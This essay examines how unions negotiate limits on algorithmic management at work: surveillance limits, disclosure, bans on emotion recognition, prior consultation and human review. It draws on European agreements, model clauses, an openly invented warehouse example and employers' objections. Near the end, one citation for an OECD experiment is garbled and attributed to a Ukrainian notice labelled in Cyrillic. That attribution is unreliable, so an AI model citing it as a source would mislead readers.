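De Stefano and Taes's article appeared in an issue of *Transfer* that also contained several comparisons between countries. Virginia Doellgast and colleagues compared how unions and works councils responded to algorithmic management in the contact centres of two telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Two other teams studied digitalisation in the car industry in Germany and Belgium, and in aerospace manufacturing in Wallonia, Denmark and Quebec. In these cases, workers' representatives had the most influence where they had formal bargaining rights, agreements that covered most of the workforce, and outside institutions that helped them build and share knowledge.

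Formal rights matter because they determine what happens when management says no. Co-determination gives German companies a reason to negotiate general terms in advance. IBM did so in 2020, when it reached an agreement with its German group works council. The agreement sorts AI tools by how much they could harm workers.

In Norway, a collective agreement has a similar effect. The 2018–2021 basic agreement between the main employers' and union confederations, which Brunnerová and colleagues reproduce, limits measures to control employees to what is necessary. If either side in a company wants a local agreement on these measures, the two must try to reach one. If they fail, each can take the case to its national confederation, an option that a union with only a right to be consulted does not have.

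A broad agreement can cover many workplaces through one negotiation. Spain's unions and employers signed a national framework in 2023 under which companies should tell employee representatives, in understandable terms, about AI used in hiring, evaluation, promotion and dismissal. Birte Dedden of UNI Europa says in WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026) that the framework requires all new agreements to include provisions on AI or digitalisation, and credits it with a wave of such agreements. The official figure for 2023, the framework's first year, was only 6%.

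Dedden had expected the Nordic countries and Germany to lead, and the surge in Spain and Italy surprised her. Spain's lead may partly reflect easier access for researchers, since Spanish agreements appear in official bulletins while German works agreements often stay inside the company. Kahancová and colleagues warn that differences between their two collections mainly reflect which agreements they happened to capture.

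In the same issue, Molina, Godino, Holtgrewe and colleagues (2023) compared Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain on both collective bargaining and other forms of employee participation. Including Hungary is useful because much of the other evidence comes from countries with strong unions. Kahancová and colleagues later found in survey work that agreements in eastern Europe cover fewer topics, while those in southern countries such as Spain and Italy cover the most.

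TransFormWork 2's *Final Comparative Report* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that unions in some countries do less because employers there use less AI. Unions, employers' organisations and researchers studied Bulgaria, Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Poland and Romania, using separate questionnaires for unions and employers in sectors such as finance, health and education. They found that AI use was highest in Ireland and Malta, but the promising practices they single out are collective agreements in Italy and talks between government, unions and employers in Poland. They found too little transparency and consultation in all seven countries. The project set out to support an EU directive on algorithmic management, so its call for more regulation is to be expected, but employers' organisations also took part.

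### Too few workers, too little expertise

One objection to relying on bargaining is that it reaches too few people. In Italy, sectoral agreements cover most employees, but in Poland collective agreements cover fewer than one in five. Most existing agreements have no terms on algorithms. The least protected workers are often in workplaces without a union.

Many unions lack expertise partly because they lack money. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Desmarais that the unions behind the successful agreements, such as CCOO and UGT in Spain and 3F in Denmark, had the budget to bring in outside experts and did so. Most other unions do not have that budget, and Jarc proposes that unions share experts across borders. Dedden adds that some unions, particularly in central and eastern Europe, are too busy with strikes and their own survival to train people on AI.

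The survey by Brunnerová and colleagues suggests that expertise is only part of the problem. They asked respondents why their agreements had no provisions on AI and sorted the answers:

- Talks had only just begun: 17
- The subject was not necessary yet, or other matters came first: 12
- The employer refused to discuss it: 7
- The union lacked information about AI: 5
- The union lacked power, resources or supporting legislation: 5
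- The union was relying on broader regulation: 4
- The company was not open about its use of AI: 3

On this evidence, the main obstacles in 2023 were that the subject was new and that unions had other priorities. Unions should become more familiar with the subject over time, and the growth since then suggests that they have. But some of the unions with other priorities may not have known what software employers used, and so had little reason to put it on the agenda. A third of the workers in Holubová's survey did not know whether their employer used such tools.

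Negotiators do not need to understand the code. Prospect, a British union, advises its representatives to spot possible problems and make the employer explain and give assurances. That works only if the employer has to answer, which depends more on law or bargaining power than on technical skill.

Unions argue that the law should make bargaining easier. When UNI Europa released the 2024 study, its regional secretary, Oliver Roethig, called for an "AI Act for the workplace" and stronger collective bargaining. Jarc wants new legislation to give unions more collective rights, partly so that they can enforce existing agreements. She describes enforcement as "very low" and says it often depends on individual employees asking management how it monitors them.

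This reply deals with the problem of expertise fairly well. A statute can require employers to disclose how a system works, as Spain's does, or to pay for an expert, as Germany's does. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents wanted to bargain over a right to advice from an outside data expert but did not yet do so. If a statute granted that right, unions would no longer have to use their bargaining strength to win it one company at a time.

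"Algorithmic Management and Collective Bargaining" deals less well with coverage. Governments can promote bargaining, and a 2022 EU directive on minimum wages already requires an action plan in countries where agreements cover fewer than 80% of workers. But a plan does not create a union in a warehouse that has none, and a right to information is of little use when there is no representative to receive it. For those workers, the limits on monitoring and automatic dismissal have to be in the law, with an inspectorate or a court to enforce them. Unions that are strong enough could then negotiate better limits.

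## What an agreement on workplace algorithms should contain

In their 2021 ETUI brief, De Stefano and Taes spend only a few sentences on what unions should write into agreements. They suggest limits on surveillance, disclosure of how employers use workers' data, criteria that make automated decisions understandable, and bans on the most intrusive tools. They also want workers' representatives to take part before an employer settles on a system. They offer no wording, but some signed agreements do. Unions have also published model clauses, which aren't binding until an employer accepts them. The model clauses below come from *Algorithmic Management: Opportunities for Collective Action* (2023), a guide by UNI Global Union, the global federation of service-sector unions, and from *Negotiating the Algorithm* (2025), a manual by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

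### Limits on surveillance

A clause limiting data collection makes the employer state what it will record and why, and keep to it. Without one, an employer can record almost everything a worker does and later use the record for a purpose nobody mentioned at the start. In 2018 two Italian unions and Partesa, a subsidiary of the brewer Heineken, signed an agreement that set such limits on a smartphone app that monitors drivers. According to UNI Global Union, the app may record speed and acceleration, warn a driver about unsafe driving and ask yes-or-no questions about road safety. The company may otherwise use only combined data on the whole workforce. It promised not to use the app to monitor individual performance or to discipline drivers.

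UNI's model clause is broader. It rules out continuous monitoring and bars employers from using monitoring results to set individual productivity targets. Employers could use the results for discipline only after an egregious violation.

Clauses that limit the use of data are easier to evade than clauses that limit its collection, because figures a manager has seen can still influence decisions. Some Canadian agreements forbid discipline based on workload statistics "unless substantiated by other evidence", but an employer could use the statistics to choose whom to watch and then gather that evidence. Deleting data early is a better safeguard. The Just Eat agreement in Spain, which Brunnerová and colleagues reproduce, requires the company to delete workers' chatbot conversations after three months and forbids using them to punish anyone.

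### Disclosure and explanation

De Stefano and Taes suggest that agreements require employers to say how they use personal data and how AI systems process it, because workers cannot correct errors in a system they know nothing about. In the signed Just Eat agreement, the company must explain how its location tracking works. It must also report changes in its algorithms to the algorithm commission, where workers and the company have equal numbers of seats. ETUC's model clause would require employers to disclose what categories of data they collect, why they collect them and who receives them.

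An employer can satisfy a vague disclosure clause by handing over a long technical document, or by naming the data without saying how much each item counts. In March 2022, Amazon workers from five European countries used data protection law to ask what the company did with their data. UNI Global Union and the privacy group NOYB, which had helped the workers, judged the replies inadequate. Negotiators can avoid many such disputes by listing what the employer must disclose, including the weight of each factor and the score that triggers action.

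Even full disclosure of this kind describes only how the system works in general. A worker who has lost shifts needs to know why the software made that particular decision, and the brief's criteria for explainable decisions are meant to provide this. The Danish cleaning platform Hilfr has signed a clause on explainable decisions. The ETUC manual recommends a model from the campaign group Privacy International, under which every algorithmic decision would come with an explanation and instructions for challenging it.

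An employer could most easily evade a clause requiring it to explain algorithmic decisions by stating each time that a score reflects several factors. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring each explanation to include what would have changed the result. With some machine-learning systems, nobody may be able to identify this. The clause then effectively bans those systems, because an employer that must justify every decision cannot safely use software that nobody understands.

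### Bans on the most intrusive tools

De Stefano and Taes would let agreements ban "neuro-surveillance", their term for both devices that read brain activity and software that infers emotions from a face or voice. These tools intrude on what workers think and feel, and the brief warns that they may also be highly inaccurate. A ban requires the employer not to buy such tools and to switch off the function in software it already has.

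The union guides differ on how strict the ban should be. UNI wants to prohibit the use of biometric data (body measurements such as fingerprints or heart rate) and the collection of data on emotional well-being. ETUC would accept biometric data if no less intrusive method is available and the employer provides safeguards. An employer could then claim that nothing else would work. But UNI's ban would also rule out a fingerprint lock on a medicine cupboard, which many workers might not mind.

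Signed agreements tend to control such tools instead of banning them. Under a 2020 agreement between the National Football League and its players' union in the United States, a joint committee must review and approve sensors that collect data such as heart rate and blood pressure. The committee can hire experts, and violations can lead to large fines. Approval may suit athletes better than a ban because, as UNI notes, players may want to earn money from their data. UNI also says that the Partesa app responds to drivers' emotions as well as their driving. A strict ban might have excluded the app, but the Italian unions accepted it and restricted what the company could do with it.

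A clause in the agreement is most useful where the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition leaves gaps. The ban has medical and safety exceptions, and it does not cover software that looks for signs of anger in the wording of an email, because such software does not measure the body. An employer could also offer headbands as part of a voluntary wellness programme. A clause that names the data the employer may not collect, whatever the purpose, would close these gaps.

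### A say before the employer chooses a system

De Stefano and Taes want unions involved in the decisions that define a system, so the employer would have to reveal its plans while it can still drop them. Norway's main employers' and union confederations have agreed to a clause of this type. Under it, the two sides should discuss how employees can help to develop or select a technology before the company makes its final choice. The company must also define what a computer system is for and talk to union representatives before using it for anything else.

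A 2015 agreement between a Canadian union and a students' association at Ryerson, a university in Toronto, requires the association, as employer, to give six weeks' notice of any technological change that affects working conditions. It can make the change only after the union agrees. UNI's model clause would require at least 90 days' notice. During that time the employer would explain its reasons, any new productivity expectations and the surveillance involved, and the union could demand adjustments.

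The Norwegian clause obliges companies to discuss participation, but not to accept what employees propose. An employer could also evade any notice clause if it can call a new system an update or a trial. For example, a vendor might add a scoring function to scheduling software that a company has used for years, so the company would have no purchase to announce. It would be safer to require notice whenever software starts to rate, rank or discipline people.

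An employer can also escape an agreement by moving the work to a contractor that has not signed one. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) found in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, that negotiated initiatives were more effective where employers faced constraints on leaving them.

### People who can overrule the software

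De Stefano and Taes criticised the proposed AI Act for not requiring trained overseers with real powers. The adopted Act requires them for high-risk systems, and an agreement could extend the rule to simpler software.

The danger is that the software's output becomes the decision. UNI Global Union says Amazon has automatically dismissed warehouse workers for missing time targets, through messages sent to their barcode scanners. To prevent this, an employer must train the people who review the software's output, give them time and accept their decisions. The Just Eat agreement requires a person to review automated decisions. In Britain, Royal Mail and the Communication Workers Union agreed in 2020 that human decision-making would remain central. UNI's model clause is more specific. Workers can appeal to a person with the power to override the algorithm, and companies should keep records of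 algorithmic decisions and the reasons for them.

Employers can still make human review meaningless by allowing five minutes per case, or by judging supervisors on the same productivity figures. Publishing how often reviewers overrule the software would help expose this. A rate close to zero would mean either that the software rarely makes mistakes or that reviewers are not really checking its decisions.

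### A worked example

The following warehouse is invented, but real warehouses regularly use algorithms to generate employees' productivity rates and work pace, according to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers' experiences.

The warehouse has 500 pickers, who fetch items for customers' orders. Each week, software flags the slowest 5%, or 25 people, however well everyone works. It calculates speed by dividing the items picked by the hours on the rota. Someone who picks 100 items an hour but spends 10 of 40 rostered hours on legally protected absence, such as sick leave, therefore scores 75. Six of the 25 people flagged this week are on the list because protected absence lowered their scores.

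The ranking is a problem for the other 19 too. If all the pickers were equally good and only luck decided who came last, the software would still flag about 93% of them at least once in 52 weeks. A company that issued a warning after three flags would warn almost half of them in that time.

| Clause | What changes in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Managers may see only combined data for whole teams | Nobody appears on an individual list, though a slow team still shows up |
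| The employer discloses the data and the formula | The software still flags 25, but the union can see that it counts protected absence as slow work |
| Every flag comes with an explanation | The software still flags 25; six can show that the hours are wrong, while 19 learn only that others were faster |
| The employer may not monitor brains or emotions | The software still flags 25, because it uses only scanner data and the rota |
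| The union takes part before the employer chooses the system | The two sides can leave protected absence out of the formula and replace the ranking with a fixed standard |
| A trained supervisor can cancel flags | The supervisor clears six people, and 19 flags remain |

If the formula were corrected, the six would leave the list and the next six slowest pickers would replace them, so the list would stay the same length. To end the automatic quota of 25, the parties have to negotiate over the ranking itself.

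A fixed standard is not automatically better. Although it lets the software flag nobody when everyone meets it, a standard that 60 people cannot meet will get all 60 flagged. The union therefore needs a say in setting the standard, partly to ensure it leaves enough time for breaks. Since January 2022, California has prohibited warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking their meal and rest breaks.

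### The later proposals

On 30 November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano published a longer list of safeguards that are not in the 2021 brief. The list is aimed at the planned Quality Jobs Act, but unions could put most of the safeguards into agreements without waiting for EU legislation.

The risk assessment they propose would cover equality, health and safety, workers' autonomy and collective rights. In the warehouse, it could reveal the problem with protected absence before the software flagged anyone, provided the assessor talked to the pickers. The Norwegian agreement contains a modest version of this, requiring the two sides to evaluate their control measures regularly. An employer assessing its own system has an interest in finding little wrong, so a joint assessment would be harder to manipulate.

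They also call for a right to independent human review. Independence matters because a supervisor who relies on the weekly list may be reluctant to admit that it is flawed. The six pickers would have a better chance with a reviewer from outside their department or a joint committee.

A duty to suspend harmful systems would fill a larger gap in the brief. Without it, the software could go on flagging people for months while the union and the employer argued about the formula. It is hard to settle who should decide whether a system is harmful, and the duty may achieve little if the employer decides. An agreement could instead require the company to switch off the system if, for example, reviewers cancel more than 10% of its flags. In the warehouse, they would cancel six of 25 flags, or 24%, in the first week, so the company would have to switch it off.

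Aloisi and De Stefano would also hold employers responsible for software they buy and keep vendors accountable for flawed products. This would stop an employer from telling the six pickers that the formula is the supplier's business. Hilfr has already signed a similar promise. To keep such a promise, a company that buys software needs a contract that requires the vendor to explain how the product works.

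Finally, they want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of systems, in place of consultation shortly before installation. An OECD survey of firms gives this position some support. TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, says in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that the consultations firms reported in the survey were mainly with managers. A firm can therefore truthfully report that it consulted its staff without having consulted workers such as warehouse pickers.

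### Employers' objections

Employers have published more criticism of new laws on algorithmic management than of particular clauses in collective agreements. BusinessEurope (2023), the main European employers' confederation, opposed new EU legislation on the subject, arguing that rules on AI already existed, data were poor and few traditional workplaces used such systems. It warned against "legislative red tape" and wanted companies to have room to develop their own responsible approaches. The OECD's later surveys weaken the claim that few workplaces use these systems, even allowing for the surveys' broad definition. Unions can also use the argument for company-level solutions, since a collective agreement is one such solution.

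Trade secrets are a more specific concern, because a vendor may fear that competitors will learn how its product works, and the employer may have promised it confidentiality. But the pickers in the example can find the error without the source code, as long as they know that the software divides by rostered hours and flags the bottom 5%. A joint committee and its experts can sign confidentiality agreements covering more sensitive details. Under UNI's model clause, some information may be confidential, but unions must still be able to consult technical experts.

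Evidence supports the objection about delay. In early 2019, the works council at Amazon's Alexa office in Berlin asked the company to stop using performance data to evaluate staff. Talks failed in May, the dispute went to an arbitration board, and the company signed an agreement only in December 2020. The agreement bars the company from using algorithmic feedback on individuals' performance and from basing promotions or dismissals on the data. This result is substantial, but it took almost two years, and a company that updates its software every month could not negotiate each change at that speed.

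General agreements can reduce the number of separate negotiations. Deutsche Telekom and its group works council have concluded several agreements on digital technology since 2016. Haipeter and colleagues (2024) describe a manifesto on AI, a digital roadmap and a new "agile" form of company agreement for IT. They conclude that the works council's involvement had important effects on how the company introduced AI. A general agreement could allow routine updates without separate negotiation and reserve the long notice period for software that ranks or disciplines people.

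Bargaining also costs money for experts, training and staff time, and employers may fear that workers will negotiate away the productivity gains they bought the software to achieve. The Norwegian agreement makes the company pay for outside experts unless the parties agree otherwise, but union representatives need management's approval to bring one in. This requirement limits spending, but it also lets a reluctant employer refuse.

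The OECD experiment by Milanez in three German manufacturing firms tests the fear about productivity most directly. According to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2025), a notice by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, participants used a computer simulation to try different design features, then sought a common position in a group discussion. They settled on a design they expected to keep the productivity gains.

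These results are encouraging evidence that giving workers a say need not make a system less productive. They are weaker evidence about the total cost, because changing a feature in a simulation is much cheaper than paying a vendor to rewrite software already in use. They cover only productivity and job quality, so the objection about delay remains unanswered.

The German setting also matters because managers there know that a works council can block monitoring software. This gives them a reason to compromise, which managers elsewhere may not have. The OECD recommends consulting workers partly because it helps firms adopt the tools. A useful next experiment would repeat the exercise in a country where the employer can end the discussion and install the original design.
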